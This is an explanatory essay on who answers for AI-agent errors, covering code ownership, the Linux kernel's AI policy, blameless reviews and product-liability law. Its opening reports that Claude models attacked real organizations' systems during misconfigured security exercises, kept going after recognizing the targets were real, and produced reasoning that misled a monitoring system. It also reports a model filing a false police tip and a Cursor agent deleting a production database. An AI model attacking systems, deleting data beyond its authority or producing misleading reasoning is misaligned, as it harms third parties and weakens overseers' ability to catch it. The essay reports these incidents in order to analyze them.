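Anthropic published far more about its own incidents, and changed its explanation within six weeks. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security exercises. The instructions for each exercise told the model to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network and said there was no internet access. But the test environment, built by a company called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake, and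 neither company knew.

The July report judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models. A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. The report argued that the false instructions had led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The evidence was mostly the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated.

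On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. By then it had also found a fourth incident. In the new report, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and two faults in the models. One was "biased reasoning", which favored whatever allowed the task to continue, and the other was "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

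Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting the runs from chosen points and editing the evidence in front of the model. Mythos 5, which had published malicious code in a public software repository, mostly continued when the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain what it did. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when the edits suggested that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model had stopped once it recognized that its target was real, which the July report described as encouraging, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

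The incidents required both the human error and the models' conduct. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Taken at face value, those figures mean using Opus 5 would have cut the risk by about 60%, while closing the internet connection would have removed it. Anthropic cautions that the simulation was designed to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

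The UK test helps separate the two conditions. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain Mythos 5's actions in the nine runs.

Some outside coverage still gave the simpler explanation after September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and pointed to the misconfiguration. Anthropic did report that the models never left their assigned task or tried to hide what they had done, but a model can be reckless while staying on task.

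Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. Milder forms appeared during training but did not become more common as it went on. Training that included more exercises in good conduct nevertheless reduced the problem.

The models' written reasoning misled software as well as people. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses another model to search records of past runs for dangerous behavior, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the records included its reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results. As with Replit's "panicked" agent, investigators learn more from what an agent did than from its commentary.

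Anthropic acted before settling these questions. In July, it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though it still described the cause as mainly operational and shared with Irregular.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

All these investigations began because someone noticed that something had gone wrong. *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026) reports that an AI program submitted a fake tip to a police website about unsolved murders on July 18, 2026. Police said the tip came from an Anthropic model and that the company notified them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

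The police therefore did not learn the tip's source until nearly three months after the model submitted it. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter had caught the tip before it reached detectives. The filter probably prevented a wasted investigation, but it also left detectives with no reason to ask where the tip came from. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended action and describes their impact as minimal.

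The false tip and the long delay had different causes. Better conduct by the model would have prevented the tip. Only someone checking the model's actions could have shortened the delay, because the police had seen nothing to complain about. The security incidents followed the same pattern. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR.

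## Rules that make a named person accountable for agent-written code

Investigators can take months to trace an error and still disagree about its causes. Software teams therefore decide in advance who will have to explain and fix a failure. Most of the rules they use for this predate AI agents.

### What the older rules ask of people

Code ownership assigns each part of a program to a person or team. On GitHub, a team can use a file to list each folder's owners, and GitHub then requests their review of any change to that folder. Owners have to know how their code works, judge proposed changes and answer for the code when it fails, even if a colleague wrote the faulty line.

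Researchers sometimes infer who owns code from who committed it. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues measured each developer's share of the commits to components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. Components with more minor contributors (developers who made less than 5% of the commits) tended to have more failures, perhaps because occasional contributors know a component less well. Agents weaken this link between commits and knowledge, because a developer's account can accumulate hundreds of commits to code the developer has never read. A firm that uses agents therefore needs to assign owners by name rather than infer them from commits.

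Many open-source projects also require a sign-off under the Developer Certificate of Origin. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced the certificate in 2004, while a company called SCO was claiming in court that Linux contained its code. A contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and email address to each patch, or proposed change. The line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's license, but not that the code works. Maintainers, who each look after part of the kernel, add their own sign-offs as they pass the patch along.

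Separation of duties comes from accounting, where the clerk who requests a payment may not approve it. GitHub applies the same principle when it bars Ruth from approving work she requested from an agent. The approver has to judge the work independently but doesn't have to guarantee it. For example, a kernel developer who adds a "Reviewed-by" line states that a patch seems sound but expressly doesn't guarantee that it will work properly.

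Professional codes set a higher standard. Under the 1999 software engineering code of the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society, engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. Daniel could not meet that requirement just by seeing the tests pass. But the code has little force, because most programmers don't need a license and can keep working after breaking it.

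### Blameless reviews

After an outage, many firms hold a blameless review, in which the people involved work out what happened and agree on repairs, and nobody is punished for an honest mistake. John Allspaw, who described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, argued that engineers who fear punishment will hold back the details needed to prevent the next failure. Suppose Daniel approved the reminders after two minutes. If admitting this would get him fired, he may claim to have read every line, and the firm would then wrongly conclude that careful reading cannot catch such faults.

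Daniel is still accountable in a blameless review. He has to give a full account and help with the repair, and he may lose the right to approve database changes until he learns more about them. The firm can discipline anyone who lies to the review or knowingly breaks a rule.

Amazon calls its version of these reviews "Correction of Error" and uses them to learn from incidents, whether or not customers noticed. It described them in the same statement that blamed the Kiro outage on user error. Blaming user error is consistent with holding these reviews if the reviewers then ask why one person's mistake could do so much damage.

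An agent's explanations can be unreliable even though it has no job to lose, as with the Replit agent that "panicked". The review therefore depends on candor from the people who directed and approved the agent's work, especially about how much of it they read.

### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's maintainers agreed in late 2025 that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting policy, *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation, came out with Linux 7.0. Its central rule is that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign off and take "full responsibility for the contribution", which extends their duty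 from the code's origin to the code itself.

A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, tells contributors that they must "understand and … be able to defend everything" they submit. If they can't, they should not submit it, and maintainers may reject it without detailed review. Maintainers can also demand extra testing, ask for an explanation or put the patch at the back of the queue. If the submitter cannot explain the code, maintainers don't need to prove that an agent wrote it or that it contains a fault.

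The kernel also used to require an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted patches. At first the tag named the tool and the model version, but the September 2026 version of the policy called only for "LLM" (large language model). In July, the developer Jeff Layton had proposed dropping the tag. In his message, which Pinchart (2026) quoted in a reply, he complained that not everyone used the tag, that it gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that he wanted to know when to review a patch as AI work, and wrote that if submitters lied about it, "that's on them".

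Three months later he supported removing the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. The maintainers agreed to drop the tag at a summit in Prague on October 8, and by early November it was gone from the published policy.

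The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change. The guidelines on tool-generated content still ask contributors to disclose the tools and prompts they used. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers want this information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent change log. LPAR, a critical blog, complains that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. This is a real loss of provenance, though the tag provided little because only a tenth of commits had it. The sign-off still identifies the person who has to deal with the defect.

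Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tested the arrangement that month. Slashdot relays reports that he had Claude Code write a fix for an old performance problem, along with its tests and initial documentation, and ran the benchmarks himself. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations overlap in a particular order. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the problem before. Reviewers knew whom to ask about the code both before and after the handover, but Torvalds had not found the fault himself.

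### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Gentoo, another Linux project, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, and the operating system NetBSD restricted them a month later. Gentoo cited copyright, quality and ethical concerns (Tux Machines, *NetBSD's New Policy*, 2024). The quality argument has weakened since then because agents write far better code than the tools of 2024, but the copyright and ethical concerns don't depend on how good the code is.

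NetBSD's guidelines, quoted in the forum thread *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, treat code from a language model as "presumed to be tainted". This presumption puts it in the same category as code copied from an unknown source. Developers need prior written approval from the core team to add AI-generated code, so named people decide whether to accept it.

QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, has also banned AI-generated code. According to daily.dev, the project concluded that contributors could not safely certify such code under the Developer Certificate of Origin, because models learn from code under many different licenses and there is no consensus on what this means for the license of their output. QEMU left room to relax the policy as the law becomes clearer.

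QEMU and Linux use the same certificate, but Linux lets a person sign and take responsibility for the legal uncertainty, while QEMU refuses a signature from someone who can't know whether the statement is true. Ruth can reduce doubt about whether the reminder code works by reading and testing it, but she can't find out by reading it whether a model reproduced it from someone else's program. QEMU's objection is therefore stronger for licensing than it would be for quality.

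A ban is about as hard to enforce as a disclosure rule, and it mainly stops honest contributors. But it can save reviewers work, since they can reject an openly AI-generated patch without reading it. Under the kernel's policy, a reviewer may have to read a lot before discovering that the submitter doesn't understand the code.

The kernel has already lost a reviewer because of that work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (2026) reports that Lorenzo Stoakes stepped down in November because of the time wasted on "AI slop". The kernel's policy is meant to shift some of the work back to submitters. An AI assistant that finds a nontrivial bug should try to reproduce it and to write and test a fix. It "must never send anything itself", so a person has to decide whether the report is worth a maintainer's time.

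### Senior approval at Amazon

A company can assign reviewers and require their approval before release more easily than a volunteer project can. In March 2026, after the outages on Amazon's retail site, The Decoder reported, drawing on the *Financial Times*, that junior and mid-level engineers there now needed a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted code changes. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors.

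Amazon says reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are "false". It does not appear to dispute Roytburg's account that the executive Dave Treadwell wrote to staff about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. The two measures could take very different amounts of time. Suppose a senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week. At half an hour per change, approving all 80 would take 40 hours, her entire working week. If only one change in ten affected a critical part such as checkout, approving those would take four hours.

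A rule for critical parts is also easier to enforce than a rule for AI-assisted changes. The repository shows whether a change touches the checkout code, but the firm often has to rely on engineers to say whether they used AI. If disclosing it means waiting for a senior colleague, some engineers will not disclose it, as many kernel contributors did not.

Senior approval might have helped in the one outage that Amazon linked to AI tools, because a more experienced colleague might have known that the wiki behind the agent's advice was out of date. A rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied, because Amazon says the outage involved no such code.

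Approval rules also fail if an agent can bypass them. In the Kiro case, several people normally had to approve significant changes, but the agent had inherited an engineer's permissions, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a summary of the *Financial Times* report. If that account is right, nobody had the chance to refuse the deletion, and the decision that mattered was the earlier one about what the agent could do without approval.

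### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) identified four barriers to accountability in computing, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited for machine learning. One is the problem of "many hands", which is that when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Nissenbaum's examples include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in its software, its design and the manufacturer's response to complaints.

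The other barriers appeared in the cases of 2025 and 2026. Developers can dismiss faults as inevitable bugs. People can blame the computer, as Jason Lemkin did when he wrote that Replit "went rogue". Companies can claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

Naming an owner helps with the problem of many hands, but it doesn't have to excuse everyone else. Nissenbaum argued that several people can each be fully accountable for the same harm. Compensation is different, because once one party pays the full sum, the others have nothing left to pay. Ruth and Daniel can therefore each owe a full explanation of the outage, and nobody has to divide the blame between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly warns that an exclusive focus on liability overlooks other valuable aspects of responsibility.

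Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know what it would do and control it. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame anyone when nobody had enough control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

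The gap is narrower for a pull request than Matthias's argument suggests. Ruth can't predict what code the agent will write, but the agent stops before the code goes live, so she and Daniel can read it, test it and refuse it. They control whether it goes live, though not how the agent wrote it. The argument applies more strongly to an agent that acts directly on a live system, because there may be no pause for review. Whoever decides to use such an agent and sets its permissions can still answer for those choices, but the wider the permissions, the less that person can foresee what the agent will do.

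### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person can also produce a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in complex automated systems and their media coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on "a human actor who had limited control" over the system. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, in EPIC's summary, protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

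One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off. The pilots then made serious errors, but "pilot error" is an incomplete explanation, because years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A reviewer of agent-written code can end up in a similar position. If Daniel has to approve 40 long changes a day, he cannot read them properly, but he is still named as the approver of each one. When one fails, the firm can blame him for approving it and leave his workload unchanged.

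Amazon's explanation of its retail outage has elements of both approaches. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and referred to an engineer's error, which draws attention to the nearest person. But it also said that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have, and that it had updated its internal guidance. Whether the engineer became a crumple zone depends partly on facts Amazon has not published, such as whether the engineer had any reason to doubt the tool's advice.

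### Assigning accountability in advance

The main reply to both worries is that a person can be accountable because of a role they accepted beforehand. A ship's captain answers for a grounding even if another officer was steering. Nobody has to calculate how much the captain contributed, because command includes the duty to answer for what happens to the ship. It also includes the power to train the crew, change course and refuse to sail.

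Without comparable powers, the duty becomes a way of choosing a scapegoat. Someone who answers for agent-written code needs enough time to examine it, enough knowledge to judge it and enough authority to refuse it. Ruth's firm could look for evidence of each before disciplining Daniel:

| What Daniel needs | Evidence that he had it | Evidence that he lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | He had an hour for 400 lines | He had 40 reviews due that day |
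| Knowledge | He knew how fast the log would grow | Nothing he could see mentioned the log's growth |
| Authority | He had blocked changes before without trouble | His manager merged changes over his objections |

The condition is stricter for punishing Ruth than for asking her to explain and fix the outage, which the firm can reasonably do even if she could not have foreseen it. If Daniel lacked time because his manager had assigned him 40 reviews, the manager should answer for the workload.

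The kernel's policy gives maintainers the authority to refuse a patch outright, but it can't give them time to review patches, as Stoakes's departure suggests. The reported Amazon rule would have moved approval to people with more knowledge, but they would have had less time for each change unless the rule also cut their other work.

Reviewers tend to run short of time gradually, without anyone deciding that they should stop reading. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how a reviewer can remain formally responsible as the volume of work grows beyond what they can examine. In an extreme example, doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches, even though each denial was made in a doctor's name.

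The article proposes measuring an institution's "accountability elasticity", or how fast its capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows relative to its operations. Suppose agents double the number of changes Ruth's team produces, while review hours rise by 20%. If review hours are a rough measure of that capacity, the elasticity is 20% ÷ 100%, or 0.2. The team could hire reviewers, merge fewer changes or limit agents to work that needs less review. If it does none of these, Daniel's approval will be a weaker check each month, although his formal duty stays the same.

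Many workplaces have yet to make a named person accountable. In a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers by the software company Asana, a third said they did not know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability in IT*. A customer or colleague harmed by an agent's mistake is worse off in such a workplace than in one with an imperfect rule, because they have nobody to demand an explanation from.

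### Authorship in science and mathematics

Scientific journals have long used the author list to assign both credit and accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to have contributed substantially to the work and to accept accountability for all of it. Authors must disclose their use of AI, but they can't list chatbots as authors because chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The kernel project's rule on sign-offs is also based on responsibility, though the project has given up on a permanent record of AI use.

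When AI does most of the thinking, a strict reading of the committee's rule could leave a sound paper with no eligible author. A person who only checks the result and agrees to answer for it may not have contributed enough to qualify, and the AI, which did contribute enough, cannot answer for the work.

Mathematicians now often have to decide how to attribute work done with AI, and they disagree about it. *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves credit for humans. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company.

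Listing Claude tells readers what produced the proof, but they still need a person or company to contact if they find a mistake. OpenAI's signature identifies a company that can issue a correction, but not a person who understands the argument. Either practice could work if the paper also named someone who had agreed to answer questions and correct errors. That person would not have to claim credit for the model's ideas.

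If a proof checker has accepted every step of a proof, the named person doesn't have to vouch for the steps personally. But the checker confirms only the formal statement it received, so someone still has to make sure that this statement means the same thing as the theorem announced in the paper.

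## How the law assigns loss when an AI agent errs

Ruth and Daniel can explain Monday's outage and help repair it, but they could not cover the clinics' losses. Suppose one clinic lost $10,000 because it had to turn patients away. An outside vendor supplied the agent that wrote the slow code, and Ruth's firm approved and deployed that code.

Two disputes can follow. The clinic seeks its $10,000 from the firm, and the firm tries to recover some of that money from the vendor. The clinic can win its claim before the firm begins one against the vendor.

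### The clinic's claim against the firm

The clinic's simplest claim is under its contract. If the firm promised that the booking system would be available 99.9% of the time each month, the three-hour outage broke that promise, which allows only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The clinic has to prove the broken promise and its loss, but not how the fault got into the code. But these contracts often limit what the supplier must pay, for example to a few months' fees.

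A negligence claim does not depend on a promise. The clinic must show that the firm owed it a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. American courts sometimes apply a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In one version, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

*cost of precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the loss*

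An hour of careful reading by Daniel would have cut the chance of an outage from 10% to 2%. If an outage costs all the clinics together $200,000, that hour would have saved them an average of $16,000, far more than the firm pays Daniel for an hour's work. The clinic might still lose in court, because courts in the English legal tradition often refuse to compensate purely financial losses from negligence.

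If Daniel was careless, the clinic can sue his employer instead of him, because an employer must generally pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. An AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not treat it as a person who can be negligent. If Ruth, Daniel and their managers all took reasonable care and still missed the fault, a negligence claim would fail, which is the legal form of the responsibility gap.

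### The Air Canada chatbot

Courts are more willing to compensate financial losses when a customer reasonably relied on a careless statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied that rule to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt booked flights in 2022 after his grandmother died. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the opposite policy, and the airline refused him a refund.

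The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal said Air Canada's argument implied that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", words that later accounts often attribute to the airline. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". It did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada had given it no information about that.

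Missing evidence also weakened Air Canada's case. The airline relied on contract terms that it never supplied and gave no figure for the bereavement fare. The tribunal inferred that the true fare would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight.

### Rulings in 2026

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a German court has since reasoned similarly. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a May ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against a cosmetic medicine company whose chatbot credited two doctors with specialist titles they did not hold. The court ordered the company to stop making the false claims, and the case did not involve damages. According to *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and permitted an appeal against its ruling. *If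 an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries.

A Chinese court reached a different result. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a user named Liang whose chatbot gave the wrong location for a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise and found no fault because the developer had warned users about errors. The facts also differed from those of the Canadian case. Moffatt bought tickets from the company whose chatbot gave the advice, whereas Liang sued the developer of a chatbot he had used for general information.

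None of these cases involved code that an agent wrote. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision like the German and Canadian ones, but American plaintiffs are testing whether they can sue vendors directly. In a discrimination case against the software company Workday, a court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

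### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

In California, neither Ruth's firm nor the vendor could avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But the clinic would still have to prove every element of its claim, and the firm could argue that nobody could have foreseen the fault, that something else caused the outage, or that the vendor was more at fault. Two business groups had feared that the bill would keep such evidence out of court, but the enacted law expressly allows it.

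The law probably changes few outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with the autonomy defense. The main benefit may be that plaintiffs no longer have to spend time and money defeating it.

### One loss and two responsible companies

Suppose the clinic sues both companies, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the firm and 30% to the vendor. Under several liability, each owes only its share, so the firm owes $7,000 and the vendor owes $3,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the clinic loses that $3,000.

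Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect the full $10,000 from either company. A company that pays more than its share can then seek a contribution from the other. The firm now bears the risk that the vendor is bankrupt, and the clinic can be paid before anyone has divided the fault.

The companies still need to divide the loss between themselves. The outage required both the code and the schedule, so a court would typically set each company's percentage by comparing how far each fell short of reasonable care, rather than how much of the outage each caused. The effect of this division on the victim depends on the law. In California personal injury cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain.

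### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything reasonable to prevent the defect. The EU has had such a rule since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly includes software.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text said December 9, but the EU corrected it in May.) The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so a fault in 2027 could fall under the old law if the firm first sold its booking system years earlier.

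The recitals, or introductory explanatory paragraphs, of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat software as a product even when customers use it as an online service. They also treat AI providers as manufacturers, but exclude "the mere source code of software" because information is not a product. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

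Ruth's firm is therefore the manufacturer of the booking system. It is less clear whether the vendor is also liable. If the agent ran inside the system and answered patients' questions, it would be a component, and the vendor could be liable alongside the firm for a defect in it. But the agent only wrote code that the firm adopted, so the vendor could argue that it had supplied a tool. The directive's articles do not mention agents that write code, which leaves courts to decide whether such an agent counts as a component.

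#### Whose losses count

The clinic cannot recover its $10,000 under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property for purely professional use
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

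Lost business is not enough by itself. The clinic has to rely on its contract or on other national law.

A patient might have a claim. Suppose a woman arrived that Monday with an infected tooth, the clinic could not find her appointment and sent her away, and she ended up in the hospital. Her medical bills and lost wages would result from a personal injury. But she would have to show that the system lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, which could be difficult to prove for booking software.

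If her claim succeeded, the firm could not reduce her compensation by blaming the clinic for sending her away, because a third party's contribution does not lower the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The firm also could not argue in its defense that the fault arrived in an update after the sale, since it controlled the update. It could not use a contract term to limit what it owed her, either.

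#### Disclosure and presumed defects

The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them, but the firm holds nearly all the evidence. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the firm to disclose the relevant records, within limits that protect trade secrets and prevent disproportionate requests. The firm may have to create a new document, such as a readable summary of the agent's log.

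A court presumes the product is defective if the firm fails to disclose evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the harm came from an obvious malfunction. Under the recitals, a product that doesn't log its operation when the law requires it to is in breach of such a rule. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.

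Another presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She then has to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. If the evidence makes a defect 60% likely, she would lose in a country whose courts normally require near certainty, but with the presumption she wins on that point unless the firm rebuts it. This patient may not need the presumption, because the engineers can reproduce the fault in Ruth's reminders. It matters more when an agent acted on a live system and nobody can repeat the run.

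#### The state of national laws

EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by December 9, 2026, and many are late. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany published its law on October 27. Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, victims generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

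The national laws also differ. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland excludes this defense. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that claimants may choose to sue in the country whose law favors them most.

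A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Neither directive therefore helps the clinic, whose loss falls outside the product rules.

### The firm's claim against the vendor

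Suppose 20 clinics each lost $10,000 and the firm pays them the full $200,000. How much it can recover from the vendor depends largely on their contract. According to an insurance industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026), standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Under that cap, if the firm pays $1,000 a month for the agent, it can recover at most $12,000. Even if a court would have assigned the vendor 30% of the loss, or $60,000, the firm would bear the remaining $188,000.

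The EU directive does not necessarily remove such caps, because its ban on contractual limits protects only the victim. The directive lets a company that has compensated a victim pursue other liable companies under national law, but it also lets a small software supplier agree with a business customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement.

Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their contracts who reimburses whom, who supplies security updates and who must share information. Access to information could decide the patient's case, because the logs the company needs for its defense may be on the vendor's servers.

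An error may also involve several vendors. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway. A customer's obvious claim would be against PocketOS, but PocketOS would have three suppliers to consider, each of which could blame the others or PocketOS itself.

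Insurance can cover losses that the firm cannot recover. An insurer can set a premium without dividing the blame for an outage between Ruth and the agent, because it mainly needs to know how often such outages happen and what they cost. But older policies may not fit the new law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns German insurance brokers of possible gaps in coverage, and Reed Smith suggests checking whether policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

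### Which company can prevent harm more cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Schneier and Sanders want the company that deploys an AI system to be liable for its mistakes. A company has to answer for mistakes by human writers or doctors, they argue, so excusing it for an AI system's mistakes would reward it for replacing them. They accept that this would make some uses of AI unprofitable. Their argument is a good reason to let the clinic collect from Ruth's firm, but it does not settle whether the firm or the vendor should bear the final cost. In the German case, Google was both the deployer and the vendor.

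When many customers face the same fault, the vendor may be able to fix it more cheaply than they can. Suppose 1,000 firms use an agent, and the vendor could spend $50,000 to make it test code on large logs. That is $50 per firm, while each firm would spend $200 to run such a test itself. But only Ruth's firm knew how fast its log was growing and that Ruth had changed the schedule. It would be expensive for the vendor to check such details for every customer.

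When two companies can each help prevent a harm, splitting the loss between them weakens both companies' incentive to take care, much as sharing output weakens each member's incentive to work in Holmström's model of teams. A negligence rule can avoid this because a company that took reasonable care pays nothing and a careless one pays for the whole loss. But the rule works only if the court can tell which company was careful, and a click on "approve" is weak evidence of care.

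### Better records or too much caution

Presumptions give companies a reason to keep better records. Suppose 100 patients each claim $5,000, and 60 of the claims are valid. If no patient can prove anything, the company pays nothing, and detailed records could only help the patients. If courts presume causation and the company has no records, it pays all 100 claims, for a total of $500,000. Records that rebutted 30 of the 40 invalid claims would save it $150,000. They might also confirm the 60 valid claims, but the company would have paid those anyway.

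American companies have a similar incentive to keep test records. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes them as a crucial defense in lawsuits. In the EU, companies may have to keep the records for years, since victims can usually sue for up to ten years after a product reaches the market.

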